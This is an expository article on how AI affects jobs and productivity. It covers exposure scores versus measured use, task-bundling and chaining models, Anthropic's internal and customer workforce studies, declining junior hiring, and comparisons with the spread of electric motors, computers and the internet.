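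13.8% of men used AI, compared with 9.7% of women. Education doesn't explain the gap, which was wider between men and women with similar education and length of service. The gap was concentrated in the most exposed fifth of jobs, where men were 7.5 percentage points more likely to use AI than women in the same occupations. Exposure scores would therefore have overstated women's use most in the highest-scoring jobs. Henseke notes that newer surveys found a much smaller gap by late 2025, so women may only have been slower to start using AI.

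### What Claude users think AI could do

Workers can also judge exposure themselves. In a survey Anthropic launched in April 2026, Claude users estimated how much of their work AI could do entirely on its own, choosing one of five bands from "almost none" to "nearly all". Their estimates were higher than observed exposure but lower than theoretical exposure, the share that the 2023 raters judged feasible.

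Anthropic explains the first gap partly by noting that nobody does every task in their occupation and that heavier users are over-represented in the survey. Its method of calculating observed exposure also keeps that measure low. The second gap exists because theoretical exposure is an upper limit on what is possible. Workers in occupations that score higher on either measure also give higher answers, so workers and raters broadly agree on how occupations rank.

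Differences between respondents help explain why one score doesn't fit a whole occupation. People with at least 15 years' experience put the share about 10 points lower than those in their first year. When Anthropic asked what AI would never be able to do, the most common answers were about judgement and knowledge of the situation, and experienced people were more likely to mention building trust and managing others. A junior and a senior accountant have the same exposure score even though they do different work. Answers were also about 10 points lower in high-income countries, and higher among people who hand whole tasks to Claude. Those people may have learned what Claude can do by trying it, or they may have delegated because they already believed in it.

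Nearly six in ten respondents expected AI to be able to do a larger share of their work in a year, and over a third expected it to be able to do most or nearly all of it by then. The expected increase was about the same in highly exposed occupations as in others, so respondents evidently don't expect AI to catch up with the exposure ratings faster in some jobs than in others.

The table lists some of the largest gaps between predicted and actual use. The predicted rate is calculated from zeta using the straight line described above. The last column gives the explanation that best fits the evidence, but none of these studies tested the explanations for individual occupations.

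| Occupation | Use predicted from score | Measured use | Likely reason for the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Receptionists and information clerks | 54.0% | 7.6% | The score overrates work done on the phone and at the front desk |
| Medical secretaries and administrative assistants | 61.0% | 16.8% | Rules on patient records, and employers who choose the software |
| Bank tellers | 51.8% | 18.1% | Fixed procedures and confidential accounts |
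| Data entry keyers | 56.1% | 26.7% | A score that is probably too high, and automation that the survey misses |
| Customer service representatives | 61.0% | 30.1% | Company systems that answer customers directly |
| Chief executives | 52.4% | 79.7% | Freedom to choose tools, and much reading and writing |
| Information security analysts | 57.3% | 85.4% | Technical skill, and a prediction that can't exceed about 61% |
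| Special education teachers | 38.6% | 70.9% | Planning and paperwork that they can do their own way |
| Computer and office machine repairers | 36.0% | 75.7% | Looking up technical information for physical work |
| Construction equipment operators | 19.5% | 60.7% | Possibly a small sample or wrongly matched job titles |

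## From single tasks to whole jobs

Two jobs can have the same exposure score and the same share of tasks on which workers use AI, yet one may gain far more than the other. The gain depends on how the tasks fit together and which ones a person still has to do.

### The time limit

Suppose AI makes 60% of a job ten times faster and leaves the other 40% as it was. Work that took 100 minutes now takes 40 + 6 = 46 minutes, so the whole job is about 2.2 times faster. If AI did its part instantly, the job would still take 40 minutes, so it can never become more than 2.5 times faster. In general,

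speedup of the job = 1 ÷ ((1 − p) + p ÷ s)

where p is the share of working time that AI affects and s is how many times faster it makes that part. Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law, after Gene Amdahl, who made the argument in 1967 about computers with many processors.

| Share of the job that AI speeds up | Ten times faster | A hundred times faster | Instant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
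| 60% | 2.2 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |

Once AI is fast, making it faster helps little unless it also covers more of the job. In the 60% row, making the AI another ten times faster raises the speedup for the whole job from 2.2-fold to 2.5-fold, while extending the original AI to 70% of the job raises it to 2.7-fold. The same calculation applies to Lijo's finding that review time limits GPT-5 to a 3.6-fold speedup on GDPval, where review is the part that AI doesn't shorten.

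According to Fortune (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that when AI does 90% of a job, the remaining 10% "kind of expands to be 100% of what people do" and makes them about ten times as productive. A tenfold gain would require AI that works instantly and whose work needs no checking.

A simple average gives a much bigger number. If 60% of a job becomes ten times as productive and 40% stays the same, the average is (0.6 × 10) + (0.4 × 1), or 6.4 times. That would be right if the worker could spend the same hours on each task as before and sell the extra output of the faster tasks separately. A consultant who can draft reports ten times as fast can't do that if each report needs a client visit. Most jobs are between these two cases, but the time limit is closer to the truth whenever a finished piece of work needs every task.

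### When the quality of tasks multiplies

The time limit takes the quality of the work as fixed. In some jobs, one bad task spoils all the others. In 1986 the space shuttle Challenger broke apart because a rubber seal, an O-ring, failed. In 1993 the economist Michael Kremer named a theory of production after it, in which output is the product of the quality of every task:

output = q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ

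*O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) studies what happens when machines take over some of the tasks in a job where output is zero if any one task has a quality of zero, even if the rest are perfect. The worker has a fixed amount of time, so when a machine takes over a task, she spends more time on the tasks she still does, which improves their quality. Gans and Goldfarb call this the "focus" mechanism.

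An invented job with five tasks shows how this works. The worker has 40 hours a week and spends eight on each task, which gives each a quality of 1. For simplicity, quality rises in proportion to time, so 16 hours on a task would give a quality of 2. Machines can do any of the tasks at a quality of 1.

| Tasks automated | Hours on each remaining task | Quality of each remaining task | Output | Machine quality needed for this step to pay |
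|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 1 | 1 | |
| 1 | 10 | 1.25 | 2.44 | 0.41 |
| 2 | 13.3 | 1.67 | 4.63 | 0.53 |
| 3 | 20 | 2.5 | 6.25 | 0.74 |
| 4 | 40 | 5 | 5 | 1.25 |
| 5 | none | none | 1 | 5 |

With three tasks automated, the firm produces 6.25 with her and would produce 1 without her, so her work adds 5.25, compared with 1 at the start. In a model that averages over tasks, machines would have taken 60% of her job and she would be worth correspondingly less. Gans and Goldfarb conclude that the usual exposure measures overstate displacement when tasks depend on each other in this way.

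The last column shows why the protection is temporary. The first machine is worth using even if it does the task less than half as well as she did, because of what she can do with the time it saves. Each later machine has to be better to be worth using, and the last has to be five times as good as she originally was. Once a machine passes that mark, the firm gets more without her. Partial automation can therefore raise the value of labour for a long time before complete automation removes it.

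Firms may also adopt machines in batches. If each machine in the example costs 1.7 units of output, buying one adds only 1.44, but buying two adds 3.63 for a cost of 3.4. A firm that tries a single machine will correctly conclude that it isn't worth the money, though two would be. Gans and Goldfarb find the same pattern in their model, where smooth improvements in the technology can lead to sudden, bundled adoption.

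The worker's gain also depends on how good the machine is. If the first machine had a quality of 0.45, it would still be worth using, but output would rise by only 10%. AI Frontiers' *How AI Could Benefit Workers, Even If It Displaces Most Jobs* (2026) argues similarly that, across the whole economy, automation can be good for workers only if it vastly outperforms them.

The weak point is the assumption that quality rises in proportion to the time spent on a task. A receptionist who can spend all day greeting visitors won't greet them five times as well. If extra time added nothing to quality, automating three of the five tasks would leave output at 1 and free 24 hours a week. Whether the firm then employs fewer people depends partly on customer demand, as with the analysts' reports earlier. *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, an article on the aleximas newsletter, argues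 that it also depends on how many tasks the job contains. If a job has only one task and that task is automated, the worker has no other task to move to.

Learning can also delay the gains from automation. In *Workflows and Automation*, the economist Philip Trammell considers tasks that teach the worker something she needs for other tasks. An analyst who stops cleaning her own data may understand it less well when she interprets it, so she keeps cleaning some of it herself even though a machine could do it. Automating the first few tasks in such a group then adds little or nothing to output. Automating the rest adds more, because workers then have no reason to keep doing the automated tasks by hand.

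### Chains of steps with one check at the end

Both calculations leave out the order in which people do their work. Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026), in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, treat a job as a sequence of steps. A person can do a step by hand or have AI do it and check the result. The person can also have AI do several steps in a row, which Demirer and colleagues call a chain, and check only the last result.

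One example is a data scientist who defines a business question, finds the data, builds an analysis, drafts a report and presents it. She could ask AI to do each of the three middle steps separately and check each result. Or she could ask only for the report, let AI find the data and build the analysis itself, and check only the report. Her job would then have three tasks instead of five.

AI sometimes fails, and she has to try again until it succeeds. The expected time for a chain is therefore

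time to prompt AI and check the last step ÷ chance that AI gets every step right

The paper gives numbers for a sequence of three steps, shown here in minutes.

| Step | By hand | Prompting and checking one AI attempt | AI's chance of success | Expected time with AI, checked on its own |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 | 25 | 95% | 26.3 |
| 2 | 6 | 3.5 | 30% | 11.7 |
| 3 | 8 | 4 | 90% | 4.4 |

If she chooses the quicker method for each step separately, she does the first two by hand and gives the third to AI, which takes 25 + 6 + 4.4 = 35.4 minutes. If she gives AI all three and checks only the last, the expected time is 4 ÷ (0.95 × 0.30 × 0.90) = 15.6 minutes. About three attempts in four fail, but each takes only four minutes. Handing over all three is quicker mainly because she avoids spending 25 minutes on the first step, which AI does reliably but which takes as long to check as to do.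 She gives AI the second step, although she is better at it, only because it comes between the other two.

All of this depends on the final check catching mistakes from earlier steps, and it may miss them because a report based on the wrong data can still read well. Demirer and colleagues note that a little extra checking for each step would not change their argument. But their model doesn't include errors that the final check misses, and those errors could make long chains much less attractive.

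The order of a job's steps also affects whether AI is worth using. Demirer and colleagues give an example with two easy steps, where AI succeeds 70% of the time, and two hard steps, where it succeeds 30% of the time. Each easy step takes eight minutes by hand, or six minutes to prompt AI and check its output. Each hard step takes six minutes by hand. If easy and hard steps alternate, the best plan is to do the whole job by hand in 28 minutes, because an easy step would take an average of 6 ÷ 0.7 = 8.6 minutes with AI, counting failed attempts. If the two easy steps are consecutive, AI can do both with a single check. Both succeed 49% of the time, so together they take 6 ÷ 0.49 = 12.2 minutes instead of 16, and the whole job takes 24.2 minutes.

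Exposure is 50% in both versions, but AI does half the steps in one and none in the other. Something similar may happen at a front desk, where calls and bookings that AI could handle are mixed in with visitors it can't handle.

The same example shows why better models can make no difference for a while and then make a large one. When the easy steps are side by side, using AI for the chain starts to save time once it succeeds on each step about 61% of the time. Improving from 50% to 60% therefore saves the firm no time, but improving from 60% to 70% saves almost four minutes. When the steps are apart, AI has to succeed on each 75% of the time before it saves any.

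Demirer and colleagues tested these predictions with the 2023 human exposure ratings and Anthropic's usage records. O*NET doesn't record the order of tasks, so they used business processes that practitioners had documented in order, and also had a language model put each occupation's tasks in order. In both datasets, the steps that people give to AI are next to each other far more often than they would be by chance. People are also more likely to give the same step to AI in workflows where they give it the neighbouring steps. Among workflows with the same share of exposed steps, those where the exposed steps are more scattered use AI for fewer steps.

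These patterns fit the model, but they don't prove that people build chains. Neighbouring tasks are often similar, so AI may simply suit both, though comparing similar steps in different workflows partly addresses this problem. The usage records also have the sorting errors described earlier, and a program that can't distinguish two adjacent tasks may split the same kind of conversation between them.

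Over a longer period, firms can change which tasks make up a job. A broad job is expensive because the worker needs every skill it involves. Splitting it up is also expensive because workers have to hand unfinished work to one another. AI lowers both costs, so Demirer and colleagues can't say whether jobs will become broader or narrower. *Endogenous Task Bundling, Skills and Automation* gives one way to tell. In its model, automation splits a job when the machine has standard connections that anyone can use, and tends to widen it when running the machine requires knowledge of the surrounding work.

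### Which tasks are left

The number of tasks AI takes over is a poor guide to its effect on pay, because automating easy tasks affects pay differently from automating hard ones. *Beyond Job Displacement* (Autor and Thompson, 2026) compares accounting clerks with inventory clerks, two office occupations that computers changed a great deal. Computers took over the simpler part of accounting clerks' work. Fewer people could do the harder work that remained, so pay rose while the number of clerks fell. For inventory clerks, computers took over more of the expert work. More people could do what was left, so employment grew and pay fell.

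*Endogenous Task Bundling* explains the mechanism by assuming that a job's wage depends on its most expert task. Consider a legal assistant who files documents, books meetings and drafts routine contracts. If AI takes over the filing and booking, her employer still has to pay for someone who can draft contracts, and she can draft more of them. If AI takes over only the drafting, it does fewer of her tasks, but she loses more because the employer can hire someone with less training for the rest.

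An exposure score doesn't distinguish between these cases, which matters especially for language models because they can do a lot of expert writing and analysis. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) gives some evidence that expertise still counts in programming. In about 400,000 Claude Code sessions between October 2025 and April 2026, people made most decisions about what to do, and Claude made most decisions about how to do it. The more a person knew about the subject, the more work Claude did per instruction. This looks more like the accounting clerks' case, but the study covers people who chose to use a coding agent, and agents have improved since.

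Demand for workers also depends on how evenly AI affects their tasks. Hampole, Papanikolaou and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Labor Market*, measured the exposure of workers' tasks to AI in US firms from 2010 to 2023. Demand fell as average exposure rose. But at the same average, demand was higher when the exposure was concentrated in a few tasks, because workers could move their effort to the others. For example, if AI can do two of one worker's five tasks completely and 40% of each of another worker's five tasks, their average exposure is the same, but only the first worker can drop two tasks and concentrate on the other three. These results mostly concern older machine learning, so they are better evidence that the mechanism exists than of how large it is for language models.

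### Attention as the bottleneck at Anthropic

Few employers have taken their use of AI far enough to show what happens to whole jobs. Anthropic has, and it studied its own workforce in October 2026. *The Agent Workforce Kit* (Dominguez, 2026) lists the evidence its researchers used, including personnel records, agent logs, calendars, hiring managers' scorecards and interviews with 17 employees.

Agents' working hours passed employees' in March 2026 and were six times as high by August. Software engineers made about five times as many code changes per person as in December 2025. But Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention* that agents spent 80% of the elapsed time in their sessions waiting for a person. Even an infinitely fast agent would make such a session only 1.25 times faster (1 ÷ 0.8), while people answering twice as quickly would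 make it about 1.7 times faster.

The delay in one session doesn't limit an engineer's total output, though, because she can run many at once. The agents wait because she is busy with the others. Her attention is then the bottleneck, and Hochstein (2026), in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, passes on the company's estimates of how long it would take to read everything that a person's agents write in a week:

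| Department | Reading time per week | Share of a 40-hour week |
|---|---|---|
| Marketing and communications | 12 hours | 30% |
| Legal, policy and trust | 26 hours | 65% |
| Finance and accounting | 43 hours | 108% |
| Engineering and research | 424 hours | 1,060% |

An engineer who spent a full day each week reading would get through about 2% of it. Nobody needs to read every word, but choosing what to read has become part of the job. The share of employees' Claude sessions spent managing agents rose from 10% to 22%, and reached 29% in the infrastructure group. Some staff have built an agent to sort requests from other agents, which don't rank their own requests well. One engineer compared the agents to children who ask for help with a juice box as urgently as for a cut finger.

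The median employee also spent 20% more time in meetings than a year earlier, and technical staff who don't manage anyone spent 16% more. Quiroz-Gutierrez attributes the overall rise partly to the company's growth and partly to its emphasis on hiring for non-technical roles, but reads the rise among technical staff as a sign that people spend more time on coordination and decisions while agents do repetitive coding.

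Hochstein, a software engineer who writes about how complex systems fail, points out that the report never discusses whether keeping agents busy matters to the business. The objection is fair, because an idle agent costs far less than an idle employee, so 80% waiting time may not be a problem. Five times as much code also doesn't mean five times as much useful software.

Wilmers and colleagues found that output rose as the same employees took up new AI tools. According to *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화* (2026), a Korean summary of their report, they compared 192 engineers who adopted agents with 74 who didn't. The adopters added far more code, and developers deleted or reversed the agents' code no more often than code that people wrote. But Wilmers and colleagues acknowledge that the engineers weren't randomly assigned to the two groups. Engineers with a lot of new code to write had the most reason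 to start using agents.

### How other companies have reorganised

Anthropic's customers are closer to ordinary employers. For its November 2026 study, *Working with AI*, Anthropic held 66 interviews at 58 US companies, including law firms, manufacturers, trucking companies and start-ups. *Working with AI* describes how firms moved staff towards work that AI can't yet do (quoted in Cawley, 2026, *The underlying approach was to shift people’s jobs toward the tasks*). Anthropic did the same with a product design team that used to write short pieces of text for its website. When AI took over the writing, the team moved on to writing instructions and tests for Claude.

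Time saved in one job can create extra work in another. According to Huxiu's *A社曝光了一份AI整顿职场魔幻实录，请甩给你那位沉迷AI提效的老板* (2026), interviewees complained of "Claude grenades". One was a seven-page set of AI-written instructions that a colleague sent to the IT team. Such a text takes the sender a few seconds, but the reader may need a quarter of an hour to work out what it means. Software that non-technical employees build with AI also creates work, because someone has to maintain it. The operations director of a large law firm planned to build a recruitment tool this way, but worked out the costs and gave up. Adding up each person's reported time savings would leave out this extra work.

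Workers may also keep the time they save with AI for themselves. An executive found that some employees were hiding savings of ten hours a week because they wanted to spend the time walking their dogs. They had reason to expect little in return for telling him. Among the uses of AI with a clear benefit, 55% raised the firm's output and 19% cut its costs, while 7% benefited employees directly and only 1% gave them more rest.

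Anthropic chose these companies for variety, not to represent the economy (Faisal 2026, *AI Isn't Firing People Yet*). All of them pay for Claude, so the study leaves out firms that tried it and stopped using it. Executives may also have described their projects favorably because they were talking to a supplier, though the interviews were anonymous and the complaints suggest that people spoke fairly freely.

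*Humans in the Loop* (Armstrong and Shah, 2026) provides evidence from outside the AI companies. Armstrong and Shah's group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology interviewed people at more than 20 companies between 2023 and 2025 and held events with more than 50. The interviews were mainly at large, established firms in health care, retail, finance and manufacturing. Google partly funded the work, so it isn't fully independent of the industry, but Google doesn't appear to have chosen the companies or determined the findings.

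These firms mostly used generative AI in three ways. It handled simple tasks, such as routine paperwork, that got in the way of more valuable work. On projects that needed input from several experts, it predicted what each would probably have said. It also helped newcomers to a subject work as if they had more experience.

In all of these cases, people moved from doing a task to supervising it. Some customer service workers, for example, now monitor a customer's conversation with a bot instead of talking to the customer. Armstrong and Shah compare this with machinists who went from operating a mill by hand to overseeing one that runs a computer program. The new job can be better or worse than the old one. Nuclear power operators have interesting, well-paid work, while people who oversee automated machines in factories often earn less. Some AI tools leave workers with tedious text review.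 Companies made different choices with similar tools, so Armstrong and Shah attribute much of the difference to management.

The most mature projects dealt with a problem the company had been trying to solve before generative AI arrived. They combined AI with other technologies and often depended on feedback from people who knew the process well. Most interviews were with managers, not the staff whose jobs changed, and they took place before agents became common at work. The study is therefore better evidence of how firms began to reorganise than of how far they have got.

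### Fewer junior jobs

Junior staff often get the well-defined tasks that AI handles best, and both Anthropic studies found the clearest change in hiring. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that the junior share of Anthropic's technical hires fell from 27% in early 2025 to 9%, and that of its technical staff from 21% to 14%. Hiring managers now put more weight on judgement and the ability to work independently, and less on specialist technical knowledge.

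Wallstreetcn's *Anthropic发布内部就业报告* reports that Anthropic tripled in size in a year and that the number of technical jobs kept growing. If the technical departments had tripled too, they would now have twice as many junior people as before, even though juniors make up a smaller share of the staff. In an April survey, about a third of the company's machine-learning managers and a fifth of its software engineering managers said they had hired fewer people because of AI.

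Researchers outside the company have questioned the report's motives and framing. Citing the Guardian, Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says AI Agents Cut Its Entry-Level Hiring* (2026) notes that the report came out shortly before Anthropic's expected stock market listing and that the company didn't respond to the newspaper's request for comment. A firm that sells agents benefits if investors believe they can replace staff, which is more reason for caution about the report's explanation than about its hiring figures. A well-known, fast-growing company can also attract more experienced applicants, which would lower the junior share even if AI had no effect.

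The customer interviews support the same conclusion, but the data are weaker. Huxiu reports that two-thirds of the companies had hired less because of AI and nine had cut outside contracts for work such as software development, customer service and legal services. Only two had eliminated jobs and laid people off. One start-up said it would need four times as many employees without AI, which counts as reduced hiring even though nobody lost a job.

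Hochstein worries that an industry that stops hiring junior engineers will eventually run out of senior ones. The time limit makes that a practical problem, because the tasks AI leaves to people are often the ones that take years to learn. Some law firms have changed their training in response. AI now drafts some of the documents that new lawyers used to write, so junior and senior lawyers review the drafts together to help the juniors learn judgement. Armstrong and Shah recommend designing jobs so that people keep learning in them, but they found no consistent evidence on how AI changes the skills firms need and no agreement on what training would teach those skills.

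## How long AI takes to spread through the economy

Firms that reorganise work around AI are doing something that earlier technologies also required, and the record of those technologies gives some idea of how long it takes. Economists call the spread of a technology across and within firms diffusion. It usually starts slowly, speeds up as the price falls and more people see the technology working, and slows again when few potential users remain. On a chart, the share of users over time forms a stretched S. The usual formula is the logistic curve:

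share = ceiling ÷ (1 + e^(−r × (t − m)))

Here m is the year in which the share reaches half its ceiling, and r sets how fast the share grows. If the ceiling is 100%, the ratio of users to non-users grows by the same percentage every year. If that ratio doubles annually, a technology with a 1% share gains about one percentage point in the next year, while one with a 33% share gains about 17.

Electric motors spread through American factories along a curve of roughly this shape. Atack and Bateman's *Power in manufacturing* gives the horsepower of factory equipment by year, which can be used to calculate the motors' share.

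| Year | Electric motors' share of factory power | Points gained per year since the row above |
|---|---|---|
| 1899 | 4.8% | |
| 1904 | 11.6% | 1.4 |
| 1909 | 25.4% | 2.7 |
| 1914 | 38.9% | 2.7 |
| 1919 | 55.0% | 3.2 |
| 1925 | 73.0% | 3.0 |
| 1929 | 82.3% | 2.3 |

These figures measure the share of work that motors did. A count of factories with at least one motor would have risen much earlier, and most AI statistics likewise count the people or firms that use AI at all. About 45% of US workers use generative AI for their jobs, but FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?* reports that in the second quarter of 2026 it assisted only 6.3% of work hours and saved 2.2%.

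Generative AI assisted 4.1% of work hours in the third quarter of 2024. Over the same period, the share of workers who had used it for work in the previous week rose from 28.2% to 39.2%. New users therefore account for about three-quarters of the growth in assisted hours. Time saved per weekly user hardly changed, at a little under 6% of working time.

On the logistic curve, these figures mean that the ratio of assisted to unassisted hours has grown by about 30% a year. The equivalent ratio for electric motors grew by about 16% a year between 1899 and 1929. If AI kept up its pace, it would assist half of all work hours around the end of 2036, ten years after reaching 6.3%. Motors took about 17 years to go from 6.3% to half.

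This is a rough projection from two survey results that rely on workers' own estimates. The maximum share of work hours that AI could assist is also unknown. If it were half, AI would reach half of that maximum, or a quarter of all work hours, in about 2033. An assisted hour may mean anything from asking a chatbot one question to supervising agents for the whole hour.

### Why electric motors took forty years to pay off

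Stanford economist Paul David's 1990 article "The Dynamo and the Computer" made electrification the standard comparison for computers. Computers were spreading fast at the time, but measured productivity was growing slowly, which puzzled many economists. David pointed out that an observer in 1900 would have been just as disappointed by electricity. Edison's light bulb appeared in 1879 and the first generating stations in the early 1880s. But at the turn of the century, only 3% of homes had electric lighting, and electric motors supplied less than 5% of the power that drove factory machines, according to Faster, Please's *The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT*.

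The explanation lies in how factories worked. According to History News Network's account of David's article, a single large steam engine drove a whole production line. Owners built factories with many floors around the engine, and the belts that carried its power all ran at the same speed. The engine's position therefore determined where each machine stood and how materials moved through the building.

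At first, owners mostly added motors to this arrangement. Under "group drive", one motor turned a section of shafting that ran several machines. This left the building and the order of work much as they were. Under "unit drive", each machine had its own motor. David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, list what followed from that change:

- Factories no longer needed heavy overhead shafts, so owners could put up lighter buildings on one floor.
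- Managers could place machines in the order of the work, and materials moved faster with less backtracking.
- Staff could alter one department without stopping the whole plant.

Devine (1983), in *From Shafts to Wires*, likewise concludes that saving energy mattered less than the extra output firms got from the same labour and capital.

Firms waited partly because their steam-era factories still worked and replacing them was not worth the cost. Electricity from central power stations also became much cheaper only after about 1914. Investment conditions were good in the 1920s, and firms built new plants in which each machine had its own electric motor.

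Manufacturing's total factor productivity (output per unit of labour and capital combined) grew by more than 5% a year between 1919 and 1929, after growing by less than 1% a year for some three decades. Growth sped up in 13 of the 14 major industry groups. Electric motors already supplied more than half of factory power by 1919, so even this fairly deep measure of use rose well before productivity growth did.

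David and Wright attribute the productivity surge partly to electricity and partly to the end of mass immigration from Europe, which helped push industrial wages 50–70% higher, relative to prices, than a decade earlier. Employers responded by hiring more carefully and keeping workers longer. Without that pressure, the surge might have been smaller or later, so this case doesn't establish a fixed forty-year delay.

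Many firms seem to be at the group-drive stage with AI. The Productivity Institute's *Businesses are investing in AI faster than they can make it pay*, a summary of research commissioned by a British technology company, reports that 89% of organisations use AI but only one in four has changed how work is done. Fewer than half have moved beyond pilot projects. AI coding tools have more than tripled the amount of code developers write, but the amount of software they release has risen by only 30%, because people still have to check, test and launch the software.

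AI may spread faster than electricity did. Factory owners had to write off buildings to reorganise around electric power, while a firm that reorganises for AI mostly has to change its procedures, records and staff training. These are also slow to change, but a firm can start changing them without waiting for them to wear out.

### The productivity J-curve

Reorganisation also distorts productivity statistics, in a pattern that Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2021) called the productivity J-curve. When a firm adopts a new technology, its staff spend time on complementary investments such as training, cleaning up data and redesigning procedures. Official statistics count those hours as labour but mostly don't count the result as output, so measured productivity falls below its true level. Later, these investments help the firm produce more, and because the statistics never recorded them, they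 count the whole increase as higher productivity.

In an invented economy, 100 workers each make one unit of goods. In the first period, ten of them stop making goods and reorganise the work for AI, which creates an asset worth ten units. In the second period, all 100 make goods again, produce 112 units and use up the asset.

| All figures invented | Before | Period 1 | Period 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
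| Workers making goods | 100 | 90 | 100 |
| Workers reorganising | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Goods produced | 100 | 90 | 112 |
| Asset created (uncounted output) | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Asset used up (uncounted input) | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Measured productivity | 1.00 | 0.90 | 1.12 |
| Productivity with the asset counted | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.02 |

Measured productivity falls by 10% and then jumps by 24%, while true productivity never falls and ends up only about 2% higher. Someone relying on the measured figures would underestimate the technology in the first period and greatly overestimate it in the second. If the economy kept ten workers on reorganisation in every period, the two errors would nearly cancel. The J shape therefore appears when investment in reorganisation is rising fast and again when it levels off.

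If the ten workers had wasted their time and created nothing, the first period's statistics would look exactly the same. A dip in measured productivity could therefore come before a boom or result from a failed investment, and only later data can distinguish the two. If only a quarter of organisations have changed how they work, much of the investment, and any dip it causes, may still lie ahead.

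### Computers and the internet at the same age

Comparisons of technologies at the same age depend on the starting date chosen for each. Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *AI and the Two Margins of Work*, start from the first usable product, which they take to be the personal computers of 1977, the commercial internet of 1995 and OpenAI's GPT-2 in February 2019. Bick, Blandin and Deming (2024), in *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI*, start from the first mass-market product, for which they use the IBM PC of 1981 and ChatGPT in November 2022.

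| Technology | Year | Share of US workers using it for work | Years since first usable product | Years since mass-market product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer | 1984 | 25% | 7 | 3 |
| Computer | 1989 | 37% | 12 | 8 |
| Computer | 1993 | 46% | 16 | 12 |
| Internet | 1997 | 16% | 2 | |
| Internet | 2001 | 42% | 6 | |
| Generative AI | mid-2024 | 33% | 5 | under 2 |
| Generative AI | mid-2026 | 45% | 7 | 3.5 |

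Generative AI has spread among workers much faster than the computer did. It reached 45% of workers 7 years after GPT-2, or 3.5 years after ChatGPT, while the computer took roughly 16 or 12 years, depending on the start date used. Bick, Blandin and Deming had first estimated that the two spread at the same pace at work. AI has spread about as fast as the internet if counted from GPT-2, and faster if counted from ChatGPT.

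AI has spread quickly partly because it is cheap to try. Computers required expensive hardware, and the internet required a modem and a subscription, but anyone with a phone or computer can try ChatGPT for free. But according to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, February 2026), while over half the population used AI in some countries, probably under 10% did across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America.

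There is no like-for-like comparison of the hours workers spent on early computers and the hours they now spend on generative AI. The 1984 government survey asked only whether workers directly used a computer for their job, so Bick, Blandin and Deming had to write new questions about time. Early computer use was concentrated in fewer occupations and may have been more intensive. Women were more likely than men to use computers at work because so many secretaries had them. A secretary who typed on one all day in 1984 probably relied on it far more than the typical AI user relies on AI now. In late 2024, only 32% of people who used generative AI for work spent an hour or more with it on the days they used it.

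The closest historical comparison for how deeply a technology is used is the electric motor, which supplied about a tenth of factory power eight years after the Niagara power line opened in 1896. AI use accounts for 6.3% of work hours seven years after GPT-2, which is not obviously ahead of that. First use of AI has spread unusually fast, but deep use has perhaps not spread much faster than usual.

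### Investments that speed up the next technology

Earlier investment can slow the adoption of new technology, as old steam plants did with electric motors, but it can also help. In *Organizational Technology Ladders*, Schubert (2026) tested whether firms that took up remote work during the pandemic adopted generative AI sooner. A simple comparison would mislead, because firms that like new technology would probably do both. Schubert therefore used outside pressure to offer remote work that was unrelated to a firm's own taste for technology. In one version of the test, the pressure came from rival employers who were likely to offer remote jobs in the places where the firm hired. In another, it came from long commutes.

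The data are US online job advertisements up to September 2024. When this pressure raised the remote share of a firm's advertisements by ten percentage points in 2021–22, the share mentioning generative AI was 0.4 points higher in 2023–24. Between occupations within the same firm, the effect was 0.7 points.

Remote work led firms to hire more people with technical and managerial skills, and firms with those skills turned exposure to AI into adoption faster. In discussions with investors, executives mentioned spending on data systems, cloud access and security in connection with both remote work and generative AI.

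However, the effect was much larger at firms that later ordered staff back to the office. Schubert takes such an order as a sign that remote work went badly, and suggests that these firms turned to AI to escape its drawbacks. Success with the previous technology may therefore explain AI adoption at only some firms. Advertisements also reflect a firm's formal plans better than its daily use of AI, and the data end before agents became common at work.

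New firms can avoid this problem because they have no old way of working to replace. Esposito and Zhang show that this mattered a lot with computers. By 1998, firms that had started in 1978 or later had 42% of US payroll employment, while employment at older firms had fallen. They also cite two studies that find 10–20% more business formation in industries where AI can help with the tasks of founding a company. But up to early 2026, new establishments in exposed industries had not created more jobs than those in similar industries. If AI spreads mainly through new companies, the computer era suggests that it would take a couple of decades to reshape employment.

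### Four views of what sets the pace

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University argue in the 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology" that AI will take decades to transform the economy, because organisations and safety rules limit the pace of adoption however fast models improve. Others expect AI agents to remove these barriers. An agent can write the software that connects a model to a firm's files, tidy the records and draft new procedures, and these tasks make up much of the complementary investment.

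OpenAI attributes low use of AI to a "capability overhang", the gap between what AI can do and what people get from it. *Ending the Capability Overhang* (OpenAI, 2026) traces this gap to a lack of access and of "agency", meaning the ability and incentive to use AI in real work. The technology analyst Benedict Evans thinks low use may simply mean the product is weak.

These views overlap, but each makes a prediction that the others do not.

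| View | What sets the pace | Distinctive prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Normal technology | Organisations and safety rules | In high-stakes work, use stays low for years after models can do the task, even among skilled and willing staff |
| Fast diffusion | How capable agents are | Use speeds up everywhere when better models arrive, without new training or reorganisation |
| Capability overhang | Access and skill | Training people on existing tools raises their use and output, with no better model |
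| Weak product | How useful the product is | Use stays occasional among people who have access and know how to use it |

Medicine fits the normal-technology view well. Clinicians use AI to prescribe treatments far less than exposure scores predict, and Utah's AI system for refilling prescriptions needed an agreement with the state before it could start.

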